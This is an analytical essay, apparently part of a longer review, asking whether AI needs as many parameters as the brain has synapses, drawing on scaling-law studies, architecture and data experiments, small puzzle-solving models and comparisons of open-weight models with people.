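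A language model does two FLOP each time it uses a parameter, so a synapse, which these estimates put at 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, is worth between half a parameter and 50. For the whole brain, the conversion depends on how fast the model runs. Kimi K3 needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it could process about 5,000 tokens a second. With the same compute, a model limited to four tokens a second, roughly the pace of speech, could use more than 10^14 active parameters. We can't determine from FLOP/s alone which of these is closer to what intelligence needs, because a smaller network can make up for its size by running more steps.

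### Dettmers's estimate and the cost of running a brain

Dettmers argued in 2015 that forecasters such as Kurzweil had badly underestimated the brain's computing power. He compared a single neuron to a small multi-layer network, added operations for the spikes in its dendrites and the chemistry inside the cell, and estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Beniaguev's results seem to support him. Carlsmith notes that running a network like Beniaguev's for every neuron could also take about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times his own central estimate.

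But the smaller copy by Spieler and colleagues removes most of that support. If each of its 10,000 parameters takes two FLOP every millisecond, 10^11 neurons need about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is still well above Carlsmith's preferred range, but it includes millisecond precision for every cell, which thinking may not require. Slow chemistry adds even less computation. A process that changes a synapse over several minutes may be essential for memory, but a computer has to update it only occasionally.

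Dettmers makes a stronger argument when he objects to measuring computers by arithmetic alone. Processors running large programs often sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other machines. Carlsmith concedes that memory and bandwidth are often the bottleneck, and his estimates assume enough of both. He mentions one brain simulation whose creator couldn't store 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths and had to regenerate the wiring at every time step.

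In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply the probabilities of ten steps that they consider necessary for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They give the lowest probability, 16 percent, to running the equivalent of one person for under $25 an hour. They therefore doubt that matching a brain will be as cheap as Carlsmith's central figure suggests.

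How convincing this is depends almost entirely on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right. A current data-centre chip performs around 10^15 FLOP/s at the reduced precision that AI uses, and rents for a few dollars an hour. The computation is already affordable if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, but each artificial worker would need a million chips if Dettmers's is.

Even the low estimate requires a lot of memory. A model with 1.5 × 10^14 parameters at one byte each fills 150 terabytes, which takes about 800 chips with around 190 gigabytes each. Renting them for one user would cost thousands of dollars an hour. However, many copies of a model, unlike human brains, can share one set of parameters, as chatbot users do now, and 800 chips can do enough arithmetic for about 800 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Sharing would save less if every copy had to keep learning on the job,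 as a human employee does, because each would need to store its own changes.

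## Experiments on the size and design of artificial networks

Researchers can train many artificial networks that differ only in size, or only in design, and compare the results. These experiments are the most direct test of whether the number of connections is the main factor in ability, because no one can change the number of synapses in a child's brain and keep everything else the same. But they compare artificial networks only with one another, mostly on predicting text, and even the largest networks in the controlled experiments have thousands of times fewer than 10^14 parameters.

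Most of these experiments measure a model's loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, but no model can do this because a writer's next word isn't always predictable.

### The first scaling laws

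Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which alternates attention layers with layers of ordinary units. Their networks had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn words into numbers. When there was plenty of training text, the loss followed a simple formula, or scaling law:

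L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 5 percent.

A transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so a designer can arrange the same number in many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Kaplan and colleagues tried both and found little difference in loss. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of depth to width, were far from the overall trend relating loss to parameter count.

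These networks were all transformers, so the result covers only the proportions of one design and doesn't show that structure in general hardly matters. Even a 3 percent difference in loss is not trivial, because the curve is so flat that, by the formula, lowering the loss that much takes about 50 percent more parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times as much compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, the largest models grew to 530 billion parameters, but developers still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

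This advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They trace much of the disagreement to Kaplan's training schedule, which shrank the learning steps at the same pace in every run, regardless of how much text it used. This made short runs look worse than they could have been and distorted the trade-off between size and data.

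They tested their rule against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. On 62 other tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent, compared with Gopher's 54.4 percent, and did worse on only four. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests.

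Chinchilla was clearly more able despite having a quarter of the connections. The cause was mainly data, because the two designs were almost the same. Both had 80 layers, though Chinchilla's were half as wide. Chinchilla also used a slightly better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which explains a little of its lead. Hoffmann and colleagues still recommend larger models whenever a developer has more compute and more text, so the result is not an argument for small models as such.

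Training that follows their rule is called compute-optimal and uses about 20 tokens per parameter. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model has a reason to make it smaller and train it for longer, because each answer then costs less. The size of a commercial model therefore depends partly on its running cost, and a developer who chose a trillion parameters may have expected a larger model to be better.

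### What a hundred times more parameters would do

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that separates the effects of size and data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is that from limited data.

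The formula can be used to estimate how much a language model would gain from having as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Suppose a developer has 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of text and increases the model from 10^12 to 10^14 parameters. The original constants, before rounding, are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849. The size term then falls from

406.4 / (10^12)^0.3392 ≈ 0.035

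to

406.4 / (10^14)^0.3392 ≈ 0.007

The data term stays at 0.072 because the amount of text has not changed. A hundred times more parameters would lower the loss by less than 0.03, from 1.800 to 1.773. The average probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token would rise from 16.5 to 17.0 percent. Even an infinitely large model could lower the loss by only 0.035.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked these constants. They reconstructed 240 training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The original fit was poor because the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20 for Chinchilla. The re-fit gives about 20. For the question of brain-scale models, though, the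 correction changes very little:

| | Original constants | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor (E) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term at 10^12 parameters | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Size term at 10^14 parameters | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Data term at 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Fall in loss from 10^12 to 10^14 | 0.027 | 0.026 |

With the original constants, the data term is already twice as large as the size term at 10^12 parameters. With the re-fitted constants, the two terms are about equal at that size, and data becomes the main limit only in larger models.

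By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, using 10^14 parameters well would require 2 × 10^15 tokens, about 130 times as many as in the example. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so it would take 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, or two million times what Gopher took. The loss would then fall by 0.05 to 0.08 instead of 0.03.

I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because the example goes far beyond the experiments. It uses 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in Hoffmann's data and 30 times as many tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts large training runs from small ones and found that its predictions became less accurate as the gap in compute grew.

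Kaplan's formula predicts a fall from 1.41 to 0.99 for the same increase in parameters. This is about fifteen times the fall that Hoffmann's predicts, partly because Kaplan's formula has no term for the unpredictability of text. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curve had to flatten eventually, and later studies have consistently found that the loss levels off well above zero. Hoffmann's formula is therefore the better guide, but nobody has trained the models needed to confirm it at this scale.

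Loss also isn't a direct measure of intelligence. The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is lower than Gopher's by only 0.046 with the original constants, or 0.026 with the re-fitted ones, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. A further fall of 0.03 could therefore bring a noticeable improvement, though the formula doesn't predict which abilities would improve. It also covers only the first stage of training. Developers now train models further to reason at length before they answer, which can greatly improve their problem-solving without adding parameters.

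### A brain-scale network with a person's reading

The formula is also evidence against the idea that people learn so well from so little text because they have so many connections. Mordecki estimates that a person encounters at most about 10^9 words by adulthood. If a transformer with 10^14 parameters made one pass over 10^9 tokens, its predicted loss would be 2.8 or 2.9, depending on the constants. A model with only about 40 million parameters could match that loss if it trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens.

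This prediction is even less certain than the last one, because Besiroglu's re-fit could not describe the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter. Their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar compute, so a real brain-scale transformer might do worse than predicted. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token, but by these formulas not nearly enough to make up for such a shortage of tokens.

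People must get their advantage from something else as well. They also learn by seeing, touching and acting, and the brain may start with useful structure or learn by a better method than gradient descent. All of these explanations could be true even if the brain needs its 10^14 synapses, but they make it unlikely that a transformer with as many connections would learn like a person.

### Depth and width again

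Later experiments have found that a network's proportions matter more than Kaplan's result suggests. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), which compares transformer variants, cites earlier work in which depth had an unusually strong effect on how well models performed tasks, as opposed to how well they predicted text.

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, also report a large effect of depth on loss. They trained 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters. A network with 64 layers and 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than one with 32 layers and 6.86 billion. By Hoffmann's formula, the difference in parameters accounts for only about 0.005 of that. The deeper network would need about 18 times as many parameters to make up the 0.12 difference through size alone.

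The 0.12 is only about 6 percent of a loss of 2, so this result conflicts with Kaplan less than it seems to. Most of the loss is unavoidable, though, so a few percent of the total can be a large share of what designers can improve. Very deep networks are also harder to train, so it is unclear whether depth itself raised the loss. A better training recipe might have lowered it somewhat.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

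Changing a network's whole design is a stronger test of how much structure matters. Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. It lacks the attention layers that let a transformer look up earlier tokens.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute such changes save. An earlier analysis of published models had estimated that in 2023 developers needed 22,000 times less compute than in 2012 to reach the same performance. To find out which inventions this reduction came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

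Most components saved less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings, including the switch from LSTMs, gives a factor of 21.7, but the actual difference between the LSTM and the modern transformer was only 7.9. Small refinements could not explain a factor anywhere near 22,000.

The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. After subtracting the unavoidable loss, they fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute, C:

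transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The larger exponent means the transformer improves faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. According to the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold.

The curves, extended to the computing budgets of 2023, imply that switching from an LSTM to an early transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. All the innovations together reduced it by a factor of 3,360, and these two account for 88 percent of that reduction on a logarithmic scale.

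A reduction in compute can be roughly converted into a reduction in parameters. If developers split compute evenly between size and data, a 352-fold reduction corresponds to a network about 19 times smaller, trained on about 19 times less text. On that assumption, one change of design helped more than a tenfold increase in parameters would have. This is strong evidence that design can matter as much as size, but much weaker evidence that it regularly does, because Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in over a decade.

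A plausible reason for the growing advantage is that the LSTM has to compress everything it has processed into its summary, and so loses details that a more capable network could have used. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which contain little information to lose.

The figure of 352 also depends on a long extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues measured small networks and extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the difference between the exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total saving in 2023 would range from 485 to 35,860. The researchers also had little earlier research on tuning large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and does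 not consider the argument conclusive.

A change of design doesn't always change how fast a network improves, but it can change the best number of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues undid four later refinements to the transformer and got an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern 0.093. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that produce text by refining many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. As in Chinchilla's rule, their best size grows at the same rate as their data. But for any given amount of computation, they do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more text than the rule prescribes, and a correspondingly smaller network.

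### Better data

Better data accounts for some of the progress that appears to come from better design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained a small model on each combination. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so better text helped old and new recipes alike.

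Patel and Han used only transformer recipes, so their comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The small gain they found from recipes fits Gundlach's finding that refinements since 2017 have saved little compute. They measured ability on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and their largest training runs used only 10^19 FLOP. They expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and poor text.

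Two networks with the same number of connections and the same wiring can differ considerably in ability because one learned from better examples. This complicates the dispute between size and structure, since neither explains the largest gain in the experiment.

### Storing many parameters and using few

Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model, stores 27 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. The design saves less compute than that ratio suggests. Gundlach and colleagues put the saving at a factor of about two, a figure they took from other studies and did not test themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which adding experts helped less as models grew, but they point out that the study trained every model on the same amount of text, which may have understated the benefit.

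By 2022, some mixture-of-experts models already had more than a trillion parameters. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.7 trillion, more than half of Kimi K3's total, but was far less capable. The total number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to ability on its own. The two models also differ in active parameters, data and training, and this comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most.

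Like the brain, a routing network leaves most of its connections idle at any moment, but the resemblance is loose. The network switches whole groups of artificial units on or off for each token, whereas the brain's neurons fire individually.

### Removing parameters after training

If a trained network still works after engineers remove many of its connections, those connections were not necessary for what it had learned. The usual method, pruning, removes the connections whose weights are closest to zero and then trains the rest a little longer. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues removed about nine tenths of the weights of AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, without reducing its accuracy. Large language models have not withstood as much pruning. In 2023, Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed 50 to 60 percent of the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters, without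 retraining them, and the models predicted text almost as well as before.

Those language models were built when developers used too little text for the size of their models. They probably had more spare capacity than a smaller model trained for longer, so it might not be possible to remove the same share from today's models.

Some of the redundancy is between layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) links the benefit of extra depth to the similarity of most layers in a model. If neighbouring layers do nearly the same thing, removing one should do limited damage.

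In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin used small image classifiers to test whether engineers could have trained a pruned network at its smaller size from the start. They pruned a trained network, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained it again. Networks with 10 to 20 percent of the original weights, and sometimes fewer, learned as well as the full network. When the same pruned networks started with new random values, they learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

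A small network could therefore learn the task, but only with a lucky combination of wiring and starting values. The researchers found that combination by training the large network first. Spare connections seem to give training more chances to find a good solution. Toddlers may need their extra synapses for the same reason, but the experiment can't establish this because learning in brains is too different from gradient descent.

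Distillation avoids this problem by training a small network to imitate a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which had 40 percent fewer parameters than its teacher, kept 97 percent of the teacher's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train. The 3 percent does not include training the teacher. As with pruning, the small network benefits from a large one trained earlier.

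### Ability per parameter

Developers now get much more ability from a model of a given size than they did a few years ago. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with capability density, which is the estimated number of parameters a model from a reference family would need to get the same test scores, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with one billion parameters that performs like a three-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

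On reasoning tests, density has doubled about every three and a half months, or risen nearly elevenfold a year. At that rate, improvements in design, data and training would raise density 54-fold in about 20 months, which equals the ratio of synapses in the neocortex to parameters in Kimi K3.

The measure compares models with other models, so it doesn't show that such a model would match a brain. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability. Developers can also train small models on material that resembles the tests or on the output of larger models, which raises the small models' scores more than their general ability.

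The trend also fails for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open-weight models, released from September 2023 to June 2026, could recall. Parameter count alone explained about 82 percent of the variation, and a tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 percentage points. If the densing law held for facts, models of a fixed size would have improved by about 15 points a year. The measured gain was less than two points a year, too small to distinguish from zero.

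These experiments are some of the clearest evidence on when size can be replaced. Better design and training can teach a small model to reason more effectively, but they have not helped it hold more facts. A model needs room to store each fact it has to recall, however its network is arranged.

The result supports the counting argument better for knowledge than for reasoning, but it doesn't imply that a model needs 10^14 parameters. By Landauer's estimate, a model with a few hundred million parameters could store the facts and images that an adult can recall or recognise. Today's large models need far more partly because they store facts about almost everything, which no person does.

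### Solving puzzles with 7 million parameters

The most striking results for small networks come from ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules are unfamiliar, so a large store of facts helps little.

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. Its design was inspired by the way the brain works at several speeds. A slow module forms a plan and a fast module fills in the details. The network then feeds its answer back into itself to improve it, until it rates the answer as good enough or reaches a limit. Sapient claimed a score of 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test.

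ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, independently checked HRM's results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32 percent of puzzles that were not available online, which ARC Prize considers impressive for such a small model. It solved only 2 percent of the puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced the score:

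- Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size cost only about 5 percentage points, even though nobody had tuned the transformer for the task.
- Allowing one round of refinement during training, instead of none, added 13 points. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- A network trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better on its first attempt than one trained without refinement, even when neither could revise its answer.
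- Training on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles helped a great deal, but 300 copies of each worked almost as well as the 1,000 that Sapient had used.

The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. Structure still mattered, but the useful part was the loop that lets a network revise its own answer.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design further. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, both as numbers. It updates the notes several times using the question and the current answer, then uses the notes to improve the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. TRM solved 45 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower, but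 the best large models have since far exceeded both scores.

The loop lets TRM do much more computing than its size suggests, because it uses the same parameters dozens of times on one puzzle. A conventional network with as many steps and separate parameters for each would be dozens of times larger. The brain can also send signals round the same circuits repeatedly, so a count of connections leaves out this reuse in both kinds of network.

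But neither model is a general reasoner. HRM trained on the example pairs of the puzzles it later had to solve, though not on the answers that ARC Prize scored. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from HRM's training, its score on the public set fell only from 41 to 31 percent, so most of its ability came from learning those particular puzzles. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code and receives no examples when it answers, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training. A person or a large language model can attempt a new puzzle without training on it first.

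TRM's score also depends partly on procedures outside the network. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes a substantial part of the score to predicting answers for many altered versions of each puzzle and then voting among them. ARC Prize found that for HRM, altering the puzzles during training mattered more than this voting.

Researchers have continued to vary the loop. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses that attribute HRM's gains to repetition instead of hierarchy. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) combines attention with fixed-memory state-space layers. Others include *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). All try to improve a specialised solver, so a good result would be evidence about puzzles more than about human-level ability.

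These models refute the version of the counting argument in which abstract puzzles of this kind need a large network. They don't show that a single system with a few million parameters could converse, plan and learn a new job. The networks can be this small because their training is narrow.

### How size and structure interact

It is hard to say whether size or design matters more, because the value of each depends on the other. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is modest in small networks but enormous in large ones. A researcher who compared the two only at small scale would conclude that design hardly matters, while one who used only the most compute might conclude that it matters most. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some designs could do worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones, in which case a laboratory without much compute would never discover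 them.

Design also determines how large a network can usefully become. Patel and Han suggest that many inventions helped mainly by making larger models trainable at all, either by keeping training stable or by spreading the work over more chips. Such inventions showed little benefit in their experiment because its models were too small to need them. Much of the progress that people attribute to size has therefore depended on better design.

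The main difficulty for the counting argument is that different designs improve at different rates as they grow. In Gundlach's curves, the ratio between the sizes of an LSTM and an equally good transformer keeps growing, so no fixed rate converts one size into the other. A fixed rate between brains and transformers is even harder to justify, since nobody has measured how the brain's abilities would change with its number of synapses if everything else stayed the same. Even a transformer with 10^14 parameters could fall short of a person if the brain's design makes better use of additional connections than a transformer does, but a much smaller one could be enough if the brain makes worse use of them.

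## What models smaller than the brain can and cannot do

Deployed models test the counting argument more directly than training experiments do, because people attempt many of the same tasks. If a model with 10^12 parameters does a task as well as people do, that task doesn't need 10^14 connections. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may come from the model's design, data or training instead of its size.

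### How large current models are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their leading models, so the test has to start with open-weight ones. The French developer Mistral (2026) reports 1.05 trillion total parameters for Mistral Large 4. Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Both totals are well below Kimi K3's. The last column compares each total with the neocortex's 1.5 × 10^14 synapses.

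| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share of the synapse count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.9% |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 0.7% |

Ergo's most compressed version takes up 626 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard disk. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, which reproduces the company's announcement, also includes Amazon's claim that Ergo ranks first among open-weight models on a set of held-out tests. If so, it beats Kimi K3 with two fifths of the parameters. But Amazon ran these tests itself, so others still need to confirm the result. Extra training can also improve a model's scores. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before releasing the weights, and its scores in coding and cyber defence rose,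 as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

### From open models to closed ones

The most capable models are closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open AI, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete.

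Because of this lag, we can learn how many parameters are enough for a closed model's abilities without knowing the model's size. If a closed model reaches some level of ability in January, and an open model with one to three trillion parameters reaches it in May, then one to three trillion parameters are enough for that level. If the lag holds, open models should match what the best closed models could do in September 2026 by about January 2027.

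The argument has several weak points. The lag is measured with combined scores, and an open model can match a closed one's total while still being worse at particular abilities. Recall of rare facts is probably one of these, because it depends heavily on the number of parameters. Developers of open models may also train them for the public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

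Some open models may have learned from the output of closed ones. If so, a trillion parameters are enough to hold an ability that a larger network learned first, but they might not be enough to learn it without that network's output. This matters less for the counting argument, which is about the size of the finished system.

The lag also changes over time. On Epoch's own capabilities index, the gap between open and closed models was five points on 1 September, compared with an average of eight. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, so the four-month lag would not last.

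These objections affect the estimate of when open models match closed ones more than the order of magnitude of the parameter count. To defend the claim that the best closed models need far more than 10^12 parameters, someone would have to identify an ability of theirs that no open model acquires even much later.

### Results against people

METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla gives a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers its current tasks too short to measure longer times reliably. With a lag of 4.4 months, open models would have reached 12 hours in the summer of 2026, about when Kimi K3 appeared.

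A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. When METR requires success in 80 percent of attempts, the tasks a model can handle are several times shorter. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, with results that are easy to check. Many jobs involve other work with results that are harder to check, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace a person for a day and a half.

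Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the test saturated. There is no good human baseline, because the problems span many specialities and few mathematicians could solve many outside their own. Astra's size is also unknown, so its score becomes evidence of what a model with 10^12 parameters can do only if an open model of that size later matches it.

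In ARC-AGI-3, players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goals of simple games by trial and error. People can solve every game. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1 percent. By September, ARC Prize had measured Astra at 62.7 percent with its standard harness, the program that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize uses scores from this harness to compare models from different companies.

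Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The network had the same parameters both times, so most of its shortfall on the standard harness can't come from having too few connections. Its need for help managing its memory is a matter of the system's structure, and more parameters might not fix it, though a sceptic could still count that need as a failing because people manage without such help.

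### Hinton's inference

In an interview from the time of GPT-3, which downes.ca reposted, Geoffrey Hinton called for a massive increase in scale as well as new ideas, noting that the model's 175 billion parameters made it about a thousand times smaller than the brain. By May 2023 he had changed his mind. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports his argument that the technology behind ChatGPT has 500 billion to a trillion connections, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person, so perhaps it has a better learning algorithm. Later that year he told CBS News that the machine seemed to have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

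OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so Hinton's count was a guess. That guess is no longer needed, because there are now open-weight models with 1 or 2 percent as many connections as the brain that store far more facts than any person knows.

How much more a large model knows than a person is uncertain. Hinton put the factor at hundreds in *Hamilton*'s report, but at about 10,000 in a 2023 discussion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded in MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*. Neither figure is a measurement. Landauer's estimate that an adult retains about 10^9 bits allows a rough check. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2,000 to 3,600 times as much, which falls between Hinton's two figures.

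By this estimate, the model holds several hundred thousand times more knowledge per connection than a person. This overstates the model's advantage, since Landauer's estimate leaves out skills such as seeing and walking, but only an enormous correction would make the two equal.

### Knowledge per word

The model was also trained on far more language than a person hears or reads. Mordecki's figures of 10^13 training tokens for a model and 10^8 to 10^9 words for a person give a ratio of 10,000 to 100,000. He gives no source for the human figure, but simple arithmetic supports the lower end. Over 20 years, 10^8 words is about 14,000 a day, while 10^9 is 137,000 a day, which would take 15 hours at the speed of ordinary speech.

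If a model reads at least 10,000 times as much as a person and retains 2,000 to 3,600 times as much, it gains roughly a fiftieth to a third as much from each word. So the model is the better learner measured by knowledge per connection, but not by knowledge per word read. Hinton bases his inference only on knowledge per connection.

At the MIT discussion, he conceded that models may store more per connection simply because they have far more experience. In a 2026 interview (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026), he said that people and models are solving "slightly different problems". A person has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only 2 or 3 billion seconds, or at least 30,000 connections for every second of life. A model has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience, which works out to one parameter for every ten tokens using the figures above.

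A learning method that suits one of these situations may suit the other badly. A language model has to store a great deal of experience in few connections, and Hinton thinks that backpropagation, the standard way of computing the changes for gradient descent, is extremely good at this. A person has connections to spare but has to learn as much as possible from each experience, so Hinton thinks the brain may not use backpropagation. His later position is therefore weaker than his 2023 claim, because it holds only that backpropagation is better at the language model's task. Nobody has shown that it would also be better at the task a child faces.

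People also learn from things other than words, which might reduce the difference in experience between them and language models. Hinton estimates in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022) that a person's eyes come to rest on something 5 to 10 billion times in a lifetime. The pseudonymous writer Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that estimates of the information in an image usually come to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At 300 tokens for each of 10 billion glances, a lifetime of seeing would come to 3 × 10^12 tokens, nearly a third of what a language model is trained on.

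But this total counts almost the same view many times, for example when someone spends an afternoon in one room. Gwern thinks most sensory input is too predictable to explain how people learn so much from so few words, and points out that blind and deaf people often have a normal ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence against the importance of sensory experience in general, because a blind child still hears, touches and acts.

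### Whether spare connections help people learn

People may be able to learn from so little data because they have so many synapses. If so, a network with a hundredth as many connections could match a person's knowledge only by reading far more than any person can. The counting argument would then be right that learning as efficiently as a person takes as many connections as the brain has, even though it is wrong that holding as much knowledge does.

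Hinton tested the brain's ratio of synapses to glances on a small task. A brain has 100 trillion synapses and makes 10 billion glances, which gives 10,000 synapses per glance. The standard training set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images, so a network with the same ratio needs about half a billion parameters. By the traditional rules of statistics, such a network should memorise the images and fail on new ones, but AIhub reports that it worked. Hinton's explanation is that the network very quickly reaches zero errors on the training images and then stops changing, before it has fitted much of the noise.

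The result shows that a huge surplus of connections doesn't necessarily do harm, but not that it helps, because much smaller networks also recognize digits well.

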